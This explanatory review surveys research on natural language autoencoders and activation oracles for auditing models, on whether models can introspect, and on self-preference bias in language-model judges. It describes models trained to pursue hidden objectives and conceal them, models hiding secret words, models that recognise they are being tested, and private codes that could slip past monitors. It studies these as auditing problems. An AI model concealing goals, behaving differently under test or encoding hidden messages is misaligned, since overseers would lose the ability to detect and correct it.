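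- They compared tests with real use. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from internal coding sessions counted as aware, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those Opus never wrote that it suspected a test.
- They steered Opus towards or away from an internal direction for "being tested". The rate rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they sampled.
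- They had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more like real requests. The rate stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, but several of the differences were within noise.

The first and third comparisons have another possible explanation. The verbaliser is a copy of Opus and can recognise exam questions, so it might pick up the topic and format from the activation and add "this is a benchmark" itself, even if the subject model had not made that connection. Changing the text would change this inference too. Steering changes the activations directly, so it is better evidence that the verbaliser can read a benchmark signal when one is present.

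The researchers claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested less often than Opus's own written text did, apparently because 50 points were too few to cover a response of several thousand tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes).

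### An explainer that already holds the secret

The subject of the audit listed in the table was a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the models that grade AI answers. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

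Agents with the autoencoder succeeded even without access to the subject's training data, a result Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study. But the autoencoder began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held information about the study, and a faint cue in the activation could have been enough for it to produce the name. Such a description may be good enough for an auditor who only wants to find the secret, but it is weaker evidence of what the subject was representing at that moment.

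An explainer that never learned the secret avoids the problem. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders that Anthropic had released for ordinary open models to fine-tuned versions trained to conceal a word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same prompt and had the verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions contained the hidden word for most of the models tested. The verbaliser had not trained on these secrets, so barring a lucky guess, the word must have come from the activations. Reconstruction was nearly as good on lightly fine-tuned models as on the originals, except for the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, where it fell noticeably. An auditor can therefore often build the explainer from a copy of the model made before the suspicious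 training.

### False details on true themes

The descriptions contain many confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and its autoencoder on ordinary text and had Haiku 4.5 check the claims that the text could confirm or refute. The verbaliser's description of a passage about Korean historical records had the right subject but included a reference to *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the passage doesn't name. As in this example, claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text.

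They found two signs that a claim is true. One is repetition, since claims that recurred in descriptions across the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be true. This is a consistency check, and one verbaliser reading ten neighbouring activations can make the same mistake ten times.

The other sign is that deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims, which may explain why confabulations survive training. For example, the name of a Korean chronicle points the reconstructor towards Korean history even if the passage doesn't mention the chronicle.

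In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested single claims more directly, using the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Each test replaced one specific claim in a description with a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference. The true share is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. The general topic seems to account for most of the score.

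These results don't show how many of the claims are false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked claims against the source text using a judge from DeepSeek, unrelated to the models they studied. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. "Unsupported" doesn't always mean false, because the source text can't confirm a correct claim about what the model is about to write. The descriptions were still informative enough that the judge, given only a description, picked the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

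Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their own autoencoders. The difference could come from the subject models, the definitions of confabulation or the judges, one of which was a Claude model checking descriptions of a Claude model. Running both judges on the same set of descriptions would show whether the choice of judge matters.

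### Changing what training rewards

One remedy is to change the reward. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual loss can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description narrows this to left or right. The reconstructor has to give a single answer, and left and right average to zero. Its smallest expected error is therefore the same as with no description, so the description gets no reward for halving the possibilities.

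Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. Ruling out up and down now helps, because the noisy version may be just as close to "up" as to the correct answer. The descriptions stayed about as useful, and the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was lower for every model:

| Subject model | Usual reward | Flow-NLA |
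|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

Most claims still lacked support, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can also favour unsupported wording.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) spent the last 50 rounds of training with an added judge that rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could refute. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false. Mossing also worked on the original method, which Anthropic now uses in audits before it releases models.

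Such a judge can correct only claims that can be checked against the text. Auditors care more about claims about the subject's reasoning, which can't be checked this way, and greater accuracy about the text doesn't guarantee accuracy about the reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing also found that after the first 100 rounds of training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying the historical period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer.

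### Private codes and shared guesses

Two models that train together can develop a private code, using words in ways that other readers wouldn't understand. Dingeto looked for such codes in small artificial scenarios, where the true content of every activation was known exactly. They appeared in all five runs of standard training, with the verbaliser writing false details that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto swapped in a second reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbaliser's output, the share of coded details that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True details kept their effect, which they would have lost if the second reconstructor were simply worse.

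Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions for hidden messages by paraphrasing them, shuffling the order of the points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow over training. They conclude that their runs show little evidence of hidden messages, but think enough training would probably produce them. Their tests are good at detecting codes that depend on exact wording or order, but might miss a code in which "mirror" stands for "lamp", because a paraphrase or translation would still mention a mirror.

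Swapping the reconstructor can catch that kind of code too, and Denamganaï tried this with two of the released autoencoders. Each test presented a true account of a conversation alongside up to eight false versions with one or two details changed. A reader had to rank them using only the verbaliser's description. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched a baseline that used a description of some other conversation, and 100% was a perfect ranking. On Qwen's descriptions, a reconstructor from Gemma's autoencoder did as well as Qwen's own, so there was no sign of a private code. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's. That advantage reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, and the reason is unclear.

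A private code therefore can't be the main reason the descriptions are unreliable. A DeepSeek judge reading the descriptions closed only 12% of the distance for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge closed more than 90% when it read the conversation itself, so the questions were not too hard. The judge could usually tell which conversation a description came from, but not which details were true.

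Shared guesses are harder to rule out. The verbaliser starts with everything the subject learned in its original training, so it can fill a gap in an activation with whatever the subject would normally predict there. The reconstructor has learned the same patterns, so its output won't expose the guess. The two don't need to coordinate, and a reconstructor from another company may make the same guess if it was trained on similar text. Denamganaï notes that the swap test doesn't separate the verbaliser's prior knowledge from what it reads in the activation.

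Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains, but they give two reasons to expect less of this than with other methods. The verbaliser sees one activation instead of the whole conversation, so it has less to reason from, and nobody asks it a leading question. Both reasons are reasonable, but the invented names and chronicles show that it still guesses. The researchers advise reading descriptions for recurring themes, treating them as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. That advice was followed in the case of the Russian replies. It is a separate question whether the descriptions contain anything that an outsider couldn't work out from the text.

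### What explainers leave out

Readers can't check for an omission the way they can check an invented detail against the text. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a particular subject can cause such omissions. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of these copies and asked the oracles for the secret word.

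Oracles did worst when they were trained on the model they examined. On subjects trained only on the secret-word task, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a subject with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a subject with the same secret. The oracle trained on the "leaf" subject had trouble identifying "leaf" but could still identify "moon", even in a subject with both secrets. Every oracle did worse on subjects trained to refuse outright when asked for the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

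A simple classifier could still identify the word from the "leaf" oracle's own activations, and the oracle's answers improved when the researchers removed the effect of fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because the word was present in the background throughout its training but was never the answer to a question. The study covers one base model and five words, and planted secrets may differ from anything a model would hide on its own. For this kind of audit, though, its results support using an oracle trained on the original model, just as the results of Blasi Núñez and colleagues support using autoencoders trained on the original model.

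Denamganaï found that autoencoders can also omit information from their descriptions. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, which showed when the hint changed its answer. A simple classifier could partly distinguish these cases from the others using the activation just before the answer, with a score of about 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemma-3-12B, the score was as high as 0.87. Yet the 465 descriptions for Qwen and the 630 for Gemma covered the question and its topic and never mentioned a hint. Denamganaï read the activations at only one position, so descriptions from elsewhere in the prompt might have mentioned it.

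## Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Despite the confabulations, researchers keep building explainers from copies of the model being explained, mainly because they expect a model to have privileged access to its own workings. Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) state this privileged access hypothesis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* as the claim that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a stronger version in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, in which a model can reach steps of its computation that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. Li and colleagues compare the model with an outsider that may read the same activations, while Barez and colleagues compare it with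 one that sees only inputs and outputs, so a model could outperform one outsider and not the other.

### What would count as evidence

A plausible self-explanation does not show that a model knows itself better than others do. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains an answer in a separate computation, after the answer exists, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever produced the answer. The model could infer a likely reason from the answer, as any reader could.

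People do this too. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose, and many people then give reasons for a choice they never made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the researchers could show this because they had recorded the original choice separately.

The usual test for language models compares a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained both models on the first model's behaviour, then had both predict how the first would respond to new prompts. The first model predicted itself better when the responses were short. It failed on longer ones, such as the name of the main character in a story it would write. It also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway it. Llama 70B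 predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

A model can predict its own answers better than another model can without introspecting. If it predicted that every model would answer as it does, it would predict itself well and others badly. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared each model with another that had nearly the same knowledge. They tested whether a model's answers about language matched the probabilities it assigns to text better than they matched the similar model's probabilities. By this stricter standard, they found no introspection.

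### Features, patches and hints

The main evidence for privileged access comes from Belinda Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned explainers on three tasks:

1. **Feature descriptions.** The explainer receives a feature's direction in place of a word's embedding and describes the texts that activate the feature.
2. **Activation patching.** The researchers run the subject on "Paris is the capital of" but overwrite some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the subject's answer changes, and to what.
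3. **Input ablation.** The subject answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

| Task | Subject | Subject explains itself | Unrelated explainer | Subject without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 70% (Qwen3-8B) | 40% |
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64% | 54% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5% |
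| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83% | 58% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 9% |

The subject model did best on all three tasks, but only after training. On the hint task, the untrained Qwen predicted that the answer would change only 8.6% of the time, although about half the answers did change.

Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on four measures of its feature descriptions. Qwen's final scores were lower, and with the same share of the data it reached only 24% to 66% of them. This matters because labelling features is expensive.

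The patching and hint scores are more trustworthy than the feature scores, because their correct answers come from running the subject model. For the feature scores, GPT-4.1-mini judges how well the explainer's descriptions match machine-written labels. When a person compared 100 pairs of these descriptions, they agreed exactly with the judge on 64 and had the opposite preference on 3.

Close relatives of the subject also have an advantage in describing its features. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the subject, and an instruction-tuned version of the subject both scored 77%. When the subject was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57%, Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34%. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the subject's.

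A larger outside model did not overcome this difference. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64% on the features of its smaller relative, but 74% after the researchers trained a layer to convert the small model's activations into the large model's format. The other two tasks did not include a stronger outside model, so it is unknown whether one would catch up on the hints task, as GPT-4o did in the test by Binder and colleagues.

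### Explanations that follow a model's own changes

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to distinguish a model's access to itself from imitation of its training labels. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answers would change if a hint were removed, using labels that described its behaviour before the training. The training also shifted that behaviour somewhat, so some labels no longer matched it. A model that had only learned the labels would keep describing its old behaviour.

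Where the old and new behaviour differed, Qwen's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that might flatter the user, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. Even after training only on Llama's labels, which agreed with Qwen's on just 53% of questions, Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama. However, its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

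The effect depended on a penalty that kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues also overwrote activations at many points in the network and measured how each change affected the answer and the explanation. The effects on the answer and the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. This is evidence that the explanation reuses parts of the computation behind the answer, which transcripts alone could not show. But each model was trained on one narrow task, so the ability may not extend to open-ended questions about why a model did something.

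Plunkett and colleagues also found a positive result, in an experiment that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes as the most carefully controlled of its kind. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to choose flats, fridges and other things on behalf of imaginary people, whose preferences came from random numbers. The training data included the choices but not the numbers. After training, GPT-4o's reports of how much each attribute mattered correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. The original GPT-4o's reports correlated at only 0.10, so common sense could not have supplied the answers. But an outsider could also estimate the weights by watching enough choices, which is how the researchers measured them.

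Singh and colleagues add that a model can predict itself by simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then reporting a property of that answer. This would count as privileged access, because an outsider can't run the same computation, but it doesn't require the model to monitor its own states. The difference between simulation and self-monitoring may not matter to an auditor who only wants accurate predictions.

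### Swapping explanations between families

Users mostly see explanations in ordinary text, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether these contain self-knowledge. In a typical case, the subject reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the subject would decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

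(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, self-explanations scored between 11% and 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help the predictors this much, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The predictors came from neither family, so a preference for explanations from their own family could not affect the result.

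| Subject's family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference, from unrounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped slightly more than an outsider's, which provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Some of the difference may come from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which an outsider could also use if allowed to read it. The Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning, and they had the smallest advantage. The test also didn't use models from the same family as outsiders, so it can't separate a model's knowledge of itself from habits that its whole family shares.

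About 5% to 15% of self-explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly here. The stated principle sounds reasonable, so a reader would need to see the second answer to tell that it explains the first choice poorly.

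### Answering without the activations

A simple control provides evidence against privileged access. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of explainer, Patchscopes and LIT, on questions that earlier studies had used to show that such explainers work. LIT is a fine-tuned copy of the subject that answers questions about a whole layer of activations. A typical question is which currency is used in a country that the subject's input mentions.

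For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activations. For Llama 3, this text-only baseline answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. For Mistral's Ministral, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence of privileged access, though the activations might still contain information that the questions don't test.

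An explainer that never sees the text may still depend on it, because activations can preserve enough of the text to reconstruct it. Millicent Li and colleagues tested this with an inversion baseline, in which they trained a separate model to turn activations back into text and then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model. When the inverter had a whole layer of activations, the Llama model again averaged 64% across the six kinds of question.

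Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments on models with no special training in introspection. In one experiment, each model predicted labels that were derived from its own activations and measured how strongly a known fact competed with a false claim in the prompt. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. A simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%, respectively.

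Explainers may also add little in realistic use. Barez and colleagues cite a later test by Karvonen and colleagues in which agents predicted how a model would behave if its situation changed. Tools for reading activations, including activation oracles, gave the agents no advantage over reading transcripts.

### Sharing a representation space

Singh and colleagues accept that models explain their own activations better than outsiders do, but attribute this to architecture. A model already computes with its own kind of activations, while an outsider has to learn to translate them. If so, the advantage doesn't require a special ability to introspect.

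This account fits the feature results from Belinda Li and colleagues well, since it explains why close siblings did as well as the subject or better, and why a trained conversion layer helped the 70B model so much. It doesn't explain the results of the hint task, where both explainers read only text and had nothing to translate. Self-simulation explains those better, because Qwen can work out its own answer to the question without the hint, while Llama has to guess what Qwen would answer.

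### Temperature and injected concepts

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random each word choice is. Gemini usually denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model knows itself better than others do in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Four models wrote sentences at low or high temperatures and then estimated the setting they had used. The researchers also showed each prompt and sentence to the same model in a fresh session, and to the other models. According to Barez and colleagues, models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

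Temperature is a hard test because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so no activation records it directly. A model could still have inferred the temperature from how unlikely the chosen words were under its own probabilities, which an outsider can only estimate. The experiment showed no sign of that advantage.

The second line of research changes the model's activations. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the direction for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. It sometimes did. A text-only baseline can't explain this, because the prompt contains no trace of the injection. But Claude might have detected only that something was unusual.

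Singh and colleagues tested that possibility on open models. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection in this condition too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. The researchers could not test Lindsey's version of Claude, which is unavailable outside Anthropic. They expect that training could teach models to tell the two conditions apart.

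### Telling a reading from a guess

A close relative can read the subject model's activations because the two share an internal format, and it can guess what the subject knows because the two learned from much the same data. Either ability can lead to the right answer on ordinary questions, so a right answer doesn't show which one the relative used. Using an unrelated model removes the shared guesses, but that model may also be unable to read the activations. When Millicent Li and colleagues trained a Ministral explainer on Llama's activations, it answered between 0% and 20% of each kind of question, compared with 41% to 84% for a Llama explainer.

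The design that separates reading from guessing keeps the shared format but gives explainer and subject different knowledge. Suppose the question is where a fictional person called Alice comes from:

| Subject learned | Explainer learned | Answer from reading | Answer from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Nothing | Norway | A stereotype based on the name |
| Nothing | Norway | None | Norway |
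| Norway | Peru | Norway | Peru |

Millicent Li and colleagues ran tests of this kind by training a Llama model on biographies of invented people. They confirmed that it had learned the biographies and used explainers that had not seen them. When each person's country, food and hobbies fitted the name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled these details among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original stereotypes more closely than they matched what the Llama model had learned. With invented names and invented details, both LIT and Patchscopes scored 0% on every attribute.

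They then reversed the roles, training the explainer but not the subject on the invented people. LIT's answers matched the biographies 27% of the time on average, about as often as when both models had been trained on them (24%). Lucky guesses account for some of the matches, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But an explainer that reported only information from the subject would have had no answer to give.

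These tests are better at showing that the explainer is guessing than at ruling out that it reads the subject's activations. A simple classifier trained on those activations also did poorly, scoring between 18% and 38%, so they may have held little usable information about the people. Millicent Li and colleagues suggest another version of the test, in which researchers find questions that the explainer and the subject answer differently and check whether the explainer changes its answer when it receives the subject's activations.

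An explainer can pass a test of this type. In the experiment by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, autoencoders did so with secret words they had never trained on. But each subject in that experiment had been fine-tuned around a single word, which was probably present in its activations across many prompts. A stored fact about one person may appear only on prompts that require it. An explainer built from a copy that predates the suspicious training therefore gives good evidence of a secret when it names one, but only weak evidence that there is none when it finds nothing.

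## How far language-model judges favour their own family

A language-model judge grades only text, so unlike an explainer it needs no access to another model's activations. Its relation to the model that wrote the text can still affect its verdict. A judge may favour its own outputs (self-preference) or those of its relatives (family preference) more than their quality warrants. Both biases are hard to measure, because people mostly use language-model judges where nobody has an independent measure of quality.

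### Telling bias from better answers

In a pairwise comparison, the judge's prompt contains a user's request, two anonymous answers and an instruction to say which is better. Many judges tend to pick whichever answer comes first, so researchers usually run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and treat contradictory verdicts as a draw.

If a judge prefers its own answers 70% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated these possibilities by using questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others. The researchers looked at cases where only one of the two answers was right. When the largest Qwen and Llama judges picked their own mathematics answers in these cases, those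 answers were right at least 95% of the time.

When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. A strong model is seldom wrong where its rival is right, so it may often pick its own answers without being biased. For the same reason, most of its picks can be right even if it is very unreliable at judging its own mistakes.

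### Four families judge one another

Most judging involves open-ended requests with no answer key. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family preference on 194 such requests. They collected answers from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, which comes from the Chinese company 01.AI. Four families form six pairs, and a judge from each family compared every pair in both orders:

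194 requests × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments.

The study measures family preference rather than self-preference, because no judge compared its own answers. Awuni and colleagues averaged the verdicts from the two orders in which each pair of answers was shown, so a family scored 1 for winning in both orders and 0.5 for winning in only one. The two verdicts contradicted each other for 55.4% of pairs. Averaging turns these pairs into draws, which removes the effect of order but also hides any favouritism on them.

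Write P(j, c) for the average score that the judge from family j gave to answers from family c. These scores form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each family of answers. An obvious way to look for bias is to compare scores along a judge's row:

row(f) = P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the three other families c.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average score of 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460, a difference of +0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, a difference of −0.004. The panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest, so even a fair judge would have scored Qwen's answers above the others. The differences alone therefore don't show that the Qwen judge is heavily biased or that the Yi judge is fair.

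Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared judges, which means reading down a column:

column(f) = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the three other judges j.

The other three judges gave Qwen 0.544 and Yi 0.421. By this measure, both families got the same lift from their own judge, +0.076.

| Family | Score from its own judge | That judge's average for other families | Row difference | Other judges' average for this family | Column difference |
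|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |

(Rounding accounts for discrepancies of 0.001.)

A little algebra shows why the two comparisons differ. Every comparison shares out one point, so each judge's scores average 0.5, and each cell can be written as

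P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c).

Here b(c) is how far family c's answers do better or worse than average with all judges, and γ(j, c) is the extra support that judge j in particular gives them. The b terms sum to zero across families, and the γ terms sum to zero along every row and column. The other three families' b terms therefore average −b(f)/3, and the same goes for the γ terms, so

row(f) = 4/3 × [b(f) + γ(f, f)]

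column(f) = 4/3 × γ(f, f).

Unlike the column comparison, the row comparison includes the quality of the answers, which raises Qwen's row difference by 0.084 and lowers Yi's by 0.080. Across the four families, the strength of the answers correlated at 0.95 with the row differences and at −0.24 with the column differences.

The effect of quality cancels out when the four families are averaged, so both methods give the same overall lift of 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

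### Checks on the 6.7 points

Awuni and colleagues also had human annotators compare 400 pairs of answers, to get a measure of quality that didn't come from language models. The annotators didn't know which models had written the answers. The two annotators who passed the quality checks agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these had verdicts from all four judges. On those 248 pairs, a judge's odds of favouring an answer were about 45% higher when the answer came from a model in the judge's own family. The figure was 47% when the regression controlled for the human verdict.

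This check is weaker than it looks, because the design made the result likely in advance. Every judge saw the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain why one judge favoured them more than another did. The Qwen judge may still be detecting real strengths in Qwen's answers that the other judges miss. One way to test this is to check whether its extra support goes to the answers that people also prefer.

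The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. When the researchers repeated the judging with smaller models at higher numerical precision, the overall lift was 6.6 points, but the lifts for Qwen and Llama were no longer clearly above zero. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the overall lift to 3.7 points. The lift was positive in all 72 versions of the analysis but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

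Even a few points can matter, since the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, was 1.09 points. That comparison only gives a sense of scale, because leaderboard win rates aren't the same quantity as the lift. More directly, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different outcome from a panel balanced across the four families on 18.5% of pairs.

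The column comparison also lacks a neutral judge. When the Yi judge favours Yi over Qwen, it lowers Qwen's average from "other judges", which makes the Qwen judge look more biased. If three of the judges each gave their own family 6 extra points in every comparison and the fourth favoured nobody, the fourth would still show a lift of 2 points. Llama's 3.4 points are therefore the weakest evidence of the four.

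### Gold judgments

Using reference judgments from models outside the families under test solves this problem. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 vote on each pair of answers and treated the majority vote as the "gold judgment". Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgments give those answers. A score above zero means self-preference.

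In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B competed against Llama-3.1-70B. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 52.3%, the Llama judge gave them 50.0%, and the gold judgments, which serve as a neutral reference, gave them 54.5%. So only the Llama judge favoured itself, overrating its own answers by 4.5 points, while the Qwen judge underrated its own by 2.2. Without the gold judgments, the gap between the two judges would suggest that each slightly favours itself.

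The gold judges are also language models and may have similar preferences. When people compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, they agreed with the gold judgment on 74. The larger model's overall win rate was 66% in the gold judgments and 63% in the human ones, so the gold judgments are better for averages than for single verdicts.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used outside judges to find pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave answers from 20 models scores out of 10, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. The researchers then measured how often a judge picked its own answer and subtracted a baseline from comparisons in which it had written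 neither answer. More capable models often had larger biases, the opposite of what Chen, Wang and colleagues found with DBG scores.

### Expert labels

Human scores avoid reliance on other models, but people and models use rating scales differently. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a regression accounts for this:

judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ × (human score) + γⱼ × [own answer] + λ × [relative's answer] + η + error.

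Each term in square brackets is 1 when its description applies and 0 otherwise. The term δⱼ captures judge j's general leniency, βⱼ captures how closely it follows the human scores, and η captures differences between grading criteria such as helpfulness and faithfulness. Judge j's self-preference is γⱼ, and its family's preference for relatives is λ. Three trained annotators scored each of 5,364 answers from nine models, and the same nine models acted as judges.

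GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings predicted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to a source text. GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on scores that mostly fell between 0.90 and 1, but the models' scores were so close that a shift of this size could change their ranking.

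Noise in the human scores could produce part of this pattern without any favouritism. If annotators miss some of the real difference between strong and weak models, a judge that detects it will score strong models higher than the annotators did and weak models lower. A strong judge would then appear to favour itself, and a weak judge would appear to underrate itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges outside the family, so noise is less likely to be the whole explanation.

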